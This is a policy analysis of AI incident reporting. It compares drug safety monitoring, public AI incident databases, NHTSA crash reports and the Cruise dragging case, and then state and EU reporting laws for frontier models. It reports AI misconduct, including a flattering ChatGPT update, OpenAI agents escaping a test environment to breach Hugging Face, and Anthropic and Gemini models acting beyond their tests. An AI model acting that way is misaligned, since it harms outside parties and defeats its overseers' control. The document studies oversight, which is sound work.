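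Dai and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Users complained loudly on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later, far faster than any drug regulator acts. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and was easy to turn into a funny post. Complaints about a model giving bad advice to a few hundred people with kidney disease would not have spread in the same way, and a proper reporting channel would be most useful for faults of that kind.

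The proportional reporting ratio could be calculated from such complaints without figures on use. Suppose 30 of 1,500 complaints about a new version of a chatbot concern medicines, compared with 200 of 100,000 about other versions. The ratio is 0.02/0.002 = 10, which would warrant investigation. Publicity would distort this ratio as it does for drugs, and possibly more, because a single popular post can prompt thousands of people to try to reproduce a fault and then complain about it.

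### What the public incident databases contain

No public reporting system of this kind is in wide use for AI. Researchers mostly rely on two databases built largely from news. Volunteers submit articles to one, the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. The other is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

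The OECD records six times as many incidents, but some may be duplicates. Its software groups articles published within four days of one another, so a lawsuit or follow-up story months later may be recorded as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

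Before a harm reaches either database, somebody must detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell others, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it. If half of all cases got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is the most likely to be included, while harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poorer country has almost no chance.

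Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with reports from California, which requires companies testing these vehicles to report every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and delays in news coverage did not explain the mismatch. When they sorted the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

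The comparison is a little unfair because the database also included crashes outside California and Tesla cars with a human driver in charge. But crashes are public and physical, and journalists often cover them, so coverage of other harms is probably worse. The databases can prove that a kind of harm has occurred, give details of how it happened and set a minimum for how often, but they are almost useless for telling whether it is becoming more common.

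### Separating harm from use

If chatbot incidents double while chatbot use triples, the risk per conversation has fallen even though more people are being hurt. To distinguish changes in risk from changes in total harm, Mengesha and colleagues first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods and classify the trend.

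| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

They call a trend unclassifiable if the evidence is too weak, as they did for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to estimates of all US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used other OpenAI figures to estimate that the chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these assumptions, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4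 million in 2025, but the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, so they classified the trend as mitigating.

The arithmetic is correct, but the improvement it shows is only what OpenAI reported about its own models. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that rate back. OpenAI measured the rate on especially difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that every other chatbot behaved the same way, including companion apps popular with teenagers. They are open about these assumptions and give the classification a probability of only 59%. An independent count of harm would make the method much stronger, but the AI Incident Database yielded only six cases involving individual people in 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations.

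Automated vehicles have a better measure of exposure, since companies report miles driven. But Abraham and colleagues found a fall in incidents per mile that could easily have been chance (p = 0.27). For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which is a poor measure of how many fakes people made. They concluded that panels of experts should decide what phase a harm has reached with help from a statistical model, because the model alone was not enough to determine this. That seems sensible, although a panel without better data may still be guessing, though with more confidence.

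### How far AI resembles a drug

A pill sold in 2004 contained the same molecule as one sold in 1999, so five years of reports concerned the same drug. An AI product may change several times in a year under one name, and the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users was in use for only about a week. Reports from before and after an update may describe different behaviour, and users usually can't tell which version answered them. A reporting form would have to record the version automatically. Even then, many versions would go out of use in less than the 13 to 39 months that Brown and colleagues needed.

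AI use also has no standard dose. One person asks a chatbot for a recipe, and another exchanges thousands of messages with it over several months. An analyst who counts users treats these two people as equally exposed. Counting conversations is not much better, because some models' safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer. The analyst would at least need to separate long use from short, as a drug researcher separates high doses from low ones.

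Diagnosis may be the hardest problem. Reviewers may well disagree about whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" self-harm, whereas doctors will usually agree that a patient's liver has failed and can take a common term for it from a dictionary. The person harmed may also never know that AI was involved. When a bank rejects a loan application, for example, its letter does not list the software that the bank used.

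In other respects AI should be easier to monitor than a drug. A report can include the exact conversation, and if the developer has kept the old version, engineers can run the same prompt a thousand times to measure how often the model fails. Doctors can't repeat a patient's reaction to a drug in this way. Developers also have usage data for their own products, while the FDA has to reconstruct exposure to a drug from insurance claims. An outside body could copy Sentinel's design by sending the same question to every large developer and receiving only counts in return, without reading anyone's conversations. It would miss open-weight models and anything that happened after the conversation ended. It would also need legal power to require answers, since the FDA's experience with doctors suggests that voluntary reporting would capture only a small share of cases.

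## Mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has legally required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, under its Standing General Order. A crash is easier to define than most harms from a general-purpose AI model, so this is a favourable test of mandatory reporting. NHTSA has received thousands of reports, but they do not show how often automated vehicles crash per mile. Reports can also be incomplete. In October 2023, the company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its first two reports.

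### Who must report, and which crashes count

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it. There were originally 108, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, software developers and operators of driverless taxis.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets stricter reporting duties for automated driving systems than for driver assistance. Driver assistance (Level 2) steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving, at least in some conditions.

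| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
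| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this margin, a company could avoid reporting a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story, lawsuit or customer complaint that it has not checked. The company must send an update if it later learns something important, but it has no duty to look for more information. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

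NHTSA publishes the reports every month, including the company's name, the vehicle model and a description of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description. Outside researchers would probably want these three items most. NHTSA still sees the withheld information but cannot share it with state governments.

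### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They now have five days. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. It adds that most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. The longer deadline therefore seems to have done little harm.

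The same amendment ended the duty to report every crash involving automated driving, however minor. NHTSA says that reports of minor bumps rarely helped its investigations. That may be true of single reports, but many together could reveal a fault before a serious crash does. For example, a car that often brakes for no reason will tend to get hit from behind. *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, a statement from the consumer group Consumer Reports, supported keeping the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

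In May 2026, NHTSA responded to public comments on the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and left the order unchanged. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to have reports independently verified because that would delay them. The order is due to expire in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version, but the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

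In July 2026, NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions for driverless cars that were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The crash-reporting order does not require a report when a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything, because no crash has occurred. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported the same month that the government was also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

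### How many reports, and what they cost

NHTSA expects to receive about 3,704 crash reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving. The agency says the driver assistance figure is consistent with the number of reports it has been receiving. Including updates to earlier reports, it expects a total of about 9,574 a year.

NHTSA estimates that each report takes a company two hours, which adds up to about $2.4 million a year across the industry. Its own analysts spend about 15 minutes on three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours on the rest, at a cost of about $0.7 million. The whole system therefore costs roughly $330 a report, not counting any investigation that follows. This is cheap for a national system, but in 15 minutes an analyst can judge only whether a crash sounds worrying, not whether the company has described it fully.

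The forecasts do not mean that automated driving is more dangerous than driver assistance. Nearly half of the expected reports on automated driving concern minor crashes that a company would not have to report if they involved driver assistance. Millions of vehicles have driver assistance, so the two totals also come from very different amounts of driving.

Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Automated vehicles usually carry many sensors and can send data to the company, so it may learn of a crash almost immediately. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some cannot send such data. Manufacturers of those that cannot may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

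Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 crashes a year that meet the reporting threshold. One has data links to its cars and learns of 95% of the crashes, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20%. They will report 950 and 200 crashes, so the company with better monitoring will look nearly five times as dangerous. A legal duty to report doesn't remove this problem, because a company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. The duty may even give companies a reason not to install data links.

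### From crashes to rates

Crash reports, like drug reports, lack a measure of exposure, in this case miles driven. Cruise did give a mileage figure after the October 2023 crash, saying it was the first time one of its automated vehicles had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. That is about one pedestrian injury per five million miles, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, which corresponds to a range from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. That range is too wide to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers. A fair comparison would also need figures for people driving on similar streets.

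The company supplied both the count and the mileage. The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Some companies disclose mileage elsewhere, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to calculate incidents per mile. Several commenters wanted changes to what companies report, but NHTSA refused to add mileage, saying the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

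Crash reports without mileage are a reasonable way to find defects, since one alarming crash may justify an inquiry whatever the crash rate, but a poor way to tell whether automated vehicles are becoming safer. Mileage would be harder to add for driver assistance than for driverless taxis, because the relevant figure is miles driven with the system on, which a carmaker may not know without a data link to its cars.

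### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

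The fullest account of what Cruise did next is a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

| Time | Time since the crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 am | 6 hours | A Cruise manager tells colleagues that the car moved with the woman underneath |
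| 3 October, 1:40 pm | 16 hours | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 3 October, 2:37 pm | 17 hours | Cruise's first written report omits the dragging |
| 10 October | 8 days | Its second report says there is nothing new |
| 13 October | 11 days | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video |
| 16 October | 14 days | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 24 October | 22 days | The DMV suspends Cruise's permit |
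| 3 November | 32 days | Cruise's third report mentions the dragging |

Before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees had learned of the dragging. They were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact, and they planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection was poor at the meeting with NHTSA. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

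A paralegal wrote the first report and later said he had not known about the dragging. NHTSA's form is meant to cover events before, during and after the crash, but some employees thought it covered only the collision. Before filing the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and about the woman in particular. One replied that there was none, referring to her medical condition, and the paralegal took this to mean there was no news about the incident either. No lawyer appears to have reviewed the second report. The third report included the dragging only after GM pressed for it.

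NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. Cruise and the DMV disagree about what state officials saw on 3 October. The law firm thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection problems might have hidden the dragging. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement from another government agency. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA.

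The law firm found no evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Neither the finding nor the admission is neutral evidence, since the law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and the admission was part of a deal to avoid prosecution.

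Whatever Cruise intended, its written reports left out details that the video showed. NHTSA says Cruise also had to add details to its reports on four other crashes. NHTSA would probably have asked for video of any crash this serious, but it cannot request video for thousands of crashes a year. An AI developer's written account of an incident could be just as incomplete, so a regulator would want access to the underlying records too.

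Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA in September 2024, and a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement with prosecutors. The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, the number of vehicles it operated and whether they had drivers, figures that NHTSA does not routinely collect from other companies. Losing the California permit probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did, because Cruise then suspended driverless service nationwide.

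### The recall of Cruise's software

NHTSA's investigation covered four incidents in which Cruise cars might not have been cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise's crash reports covered two of them, including the crash on 2 October. The other two had appeared only on social media. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a process that can lead to a recall.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update about a month after the crash, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA had opened its investigation two weeks after the crash. The investigation may have prompted the recall, but Cruise also had to convince California that it had corrected the problem before it could get its permit back.

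A month is short compared with most of the delays in aviation and drug safety. Even so, Cruise kept driverless cars on California's roads until the state stopped them on day 22, although Cruise staff had known about the dragging within six hours. The state could act because it controlled the permit. NHTSA now wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state ones. That would spare companies from reporting the same crash in several formats, but in this case a state regulator took the cars off the road. NHTSA's own investigation was still open almost a year after the crash.

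## Incident-reporting laws for advanced AI models

An AI incident is harder to recognise than a car crash, so lawmakers who want reports about general-purpose AI models first have to define one. They have mostly limited the definition to severe harm. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois have all passed reporting laws, although those in New York and Illinois do not take effect until January 2027. The reporting thresholds are high. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said this fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

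### What each law requires

The three state laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and death or injury results;
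- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) use essentially the same definition of an incident.

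The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents", one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the other for the most powerful general-purpose models. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. If a chatbot contributed to one person's suicide, that could meet the EU's definition but probably not California's.

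| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National regulators | Set by each member state | Originally August 2026 (see below) |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of yearly sales | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
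| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

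In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists the penalties. The Illinois law was signed on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

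The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. If engineers find suspicious logs on day 10 and confirm on day 40 that a model escaped, the company could argue that its California report is not due until day 55, but its Illinois report might be due on day 13.

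Neither deadline shortens the time it takes to detect an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while the company was testing it. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A 72-hour limit might have shortened this delay of more than two months by a few days.

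A California report must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Carmakers, by contrast, must update their crash reports, but Cruise's reports were still incomplete.

The state fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation. California can fine only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

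Most of what developers report will stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contains a similar exemption and requires the first summary by January 2029. An encyclopedia entry on New York's law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also mentions annual reports. The EU's law requires authorities to protect companies' trade secrets.

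### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The breach doesn't fit the first three of California's categories, because it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but this one did far too little harm to qualify.

The fourth category comes closer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test measured their hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. But the event qualifies only if the agents also deceived OpenAI, which is different from exploiting a technical weakness, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not explain how to judge either condition. The developer judges them first, and if it decides that an event does not qualify, the state may never learn of it.

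*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that the California officials concluded the breach was below the threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met the state definition.

Two other parts of SB 53 could bring such an event to the state's attention. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. But these routes depend on the company's own assessment or on an employee who is willing to come forward.

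Lawyers disagree about whether the breach was reportable in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach, because it did not cause any of the harms on the EU's list. Non-binding Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which supports the view that it was reportable.

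OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, so nobody had to settle the question. The notification helped the regulator, but the next developer could still read the law differently. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the duty, reporting incidents of this kind may be largely voluntary in practice.

### The European Commission's inquiries

Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the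 use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. They said the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. But a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

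The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some legal experts doubt that the law applies to them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers them, the EU could regulate a model once it is on the market but might have little power over the tests in which it first broke into someone else's systems.

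Even so, the AI Office has got further than any state regulator. It could demand information from both companies without first proving that either incident was reportable.

### The White House's demand and the federal guidance

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe narrower rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, but most known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it.

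In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to report such incidents and repair any damage immediately. Within days, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. Merken and Scarcella had found no general duty of this kind in federal law the month before, so the demand probably depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

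The next day, the US cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency and NIST issued voluntary guidance on how to handle incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

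Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as a control incident, and the visa applications probably would too. American developers are therefore required to follow only the narrower of the two definitions.

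### Whether post-release duties were visible in recorded incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looks for signs of monitoring and reporting in 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database between 2020 and 2026. It started with 1,365 records and excluded scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. Software searched the news reports and other data on each incident for evidence that someone had done what the EU's AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework or the EU's data-protection law calls for.

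In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty to be relevant, it found no evidence of a report in 82.9%. The organisations involved often acted once a problem was known, and 57.5% of incidents led to a recall, suspension or withdrawal of the system. But an organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the rest to light.

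These figures do not show that companies broke the law in most cases. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were not in force for most of the period, and many incidents happened outside the EU. A company could also have sent a regulator a confidential report that never appeared in the news. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect poor public records rather than a failure to act, and that the database probably includes too few of the problems companies caught and fixed themselves.

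The study found that 87.5% of incidents that organisations detected themselves fully or partly met the AI Act's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap comes from the scoring method, because the software used how an incident was detected as one factor in scoring whether monitoring had taken place. The study is better evidence that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone monitored a system or reported its failures.

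### Voluntary, mandatory and hybrid reporting

Events in 2026 give some support to voluntary disclosure. OpenAI told the public and the EU about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic reported several incidents itself. But companies also chose when and how to disclose. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before reporting the breach. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

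Supporters of mandatory reporting want to take these decisions away from developers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal duty to report and for treating advanced AI as critical to national security, like nuclear power and aviation. A legal duty makes it risky for developers to stay silent, but it covers only the events that lawmakers thought to define. The Hugging Face breach apparently fell outside California's reporting duty.

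*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents to an independent outside body. They and their staff could report other incidents voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could report through a separate channel, which could reveal harms that developers don't know about. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases, and AI systems would record data for investigators, somewhat like flight recorders.

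Dixon and Frase want one authority to set minimum reporting requirements for everyone because of weaknesses in how other industries report incidents. Voluntary reporting in healthcare produced few reports, and US states adopted a national list of serious medical events in different ways, which made their data hard to combine. The three state AI laws avoid part of this problem because they share a definition, although their deadlines and the recipients of reports differ.

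The main difficulty with a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting is that a developer may not volunteer a near miss to the body that could fine it for a late mandatory report. Voluntary reports would probably need to go to a separate body, as in aviation. California already has some elements of a hybrid, since it accepts reports from the public and encourages voluntary reports on less powerful models. But officials are only required to review reports from developers of frontier models, and a developer gets no immunity for volunteering a report.

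### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for the state and EU systems:

- require reports of near misses;
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
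- try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reports seem unlikely to overwhelm regulators. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events. If developers reported ten harmful incidents a year, that ratio would mean another 3,000 reports. NHTSA's analysts spend about 41 minutes on an average crash report, so at that pace the extra reports would take about 2,050 hours a year, or the work of one or two employees. However, an agent's logs could take far longer to read than a crash report.

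The definition of a near miss matters more than the ratio. If every action blocked by a safeguard counted as a near miss, one developer might file thousands of reports a day. A regulator could ask for immediate reports only when an agent got past its last safeguard, and periodic totals of everything else.

Reporting on tests raises a similar problem, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Developers might run demanding tests less often if they had to report each alarming result. A narrower rule could cover only events that went beyond what the test allowed, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and would leave developers free to run demanding tests inside a secure environment.

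Independent investigators would need access and expertise that mostly only the companies have. One possible answer is the NTSB's approach, in which company engineers help gather facts but take no part in the analysis. Preserving data would help investigators, but it means storing more personal information for longer.

Better ways to identify agents would help victims who cannot tell whose system attacked them. GovAI notes that some recent incidents became public only because researchers, government testers or the companies that agents had breached disclosed them. But a criminal running an open-weight model could remove any identifying label. Labels would therefore be most useful for accidents involving the major developers' own agents, which are the incidents these laws mainly concern.

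A safe harbour is harder to design. As Hoefer points out, a candid report might explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. This would help other developers, but also anyone suing or prosecuting the company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay in advance and get the money back gradually if they participate in good faith. This might help because immunity alone is worth little to a developer that nobody would otherwise catch.

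A safe harbour could shield negligence. A developer might skip a basic precaution, report the resulting breach promptly and escape any penalty. Aviation limits this risk by excluding crimes and accidents from its penalty waiver. An AI safe harbour could exclude reckless conduct, late reports and incidents that harmed outsiders. It could also keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs available as evidence, so that victims could still sue.

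Under those limits, the Hugging Face breach would not qualify for the safe harbour, because the agents harmed another company. This exclusion seems right, but it means a safe harbour would do little to get the most serious incidents reported. A legal duty to report would have to cover those, while the safe harbour encouraged developers to be open about near misses. GovAI proposes only pilot schemes, which is sensible given how little evidence there is on whether a safe harbour would lead AI developers to report more.

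The recommendation to share lessons conflicts with the secrecy in the current laws. There is a good case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers, and companies may write more frankly if competitors cannot read their reports. But the public will probably learn little from anonymised summaries. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if California received two reports in a year, any useful detail might identify the developer. Officials would have to leave it out or give up anonymity.

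One compromise would be to publish the cause and the repair once the developer has fixed the weakness, and to share the technical details only with other developers and regulators. The regulator would still have to check that the repair worked, which takes expertise that a state emergency office may not have. This approach also would not help with incidents that developers never report. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The current reporting threshold makes that difficult because it excludes most of the events that regulators could learn from before a catastrophe.

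## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

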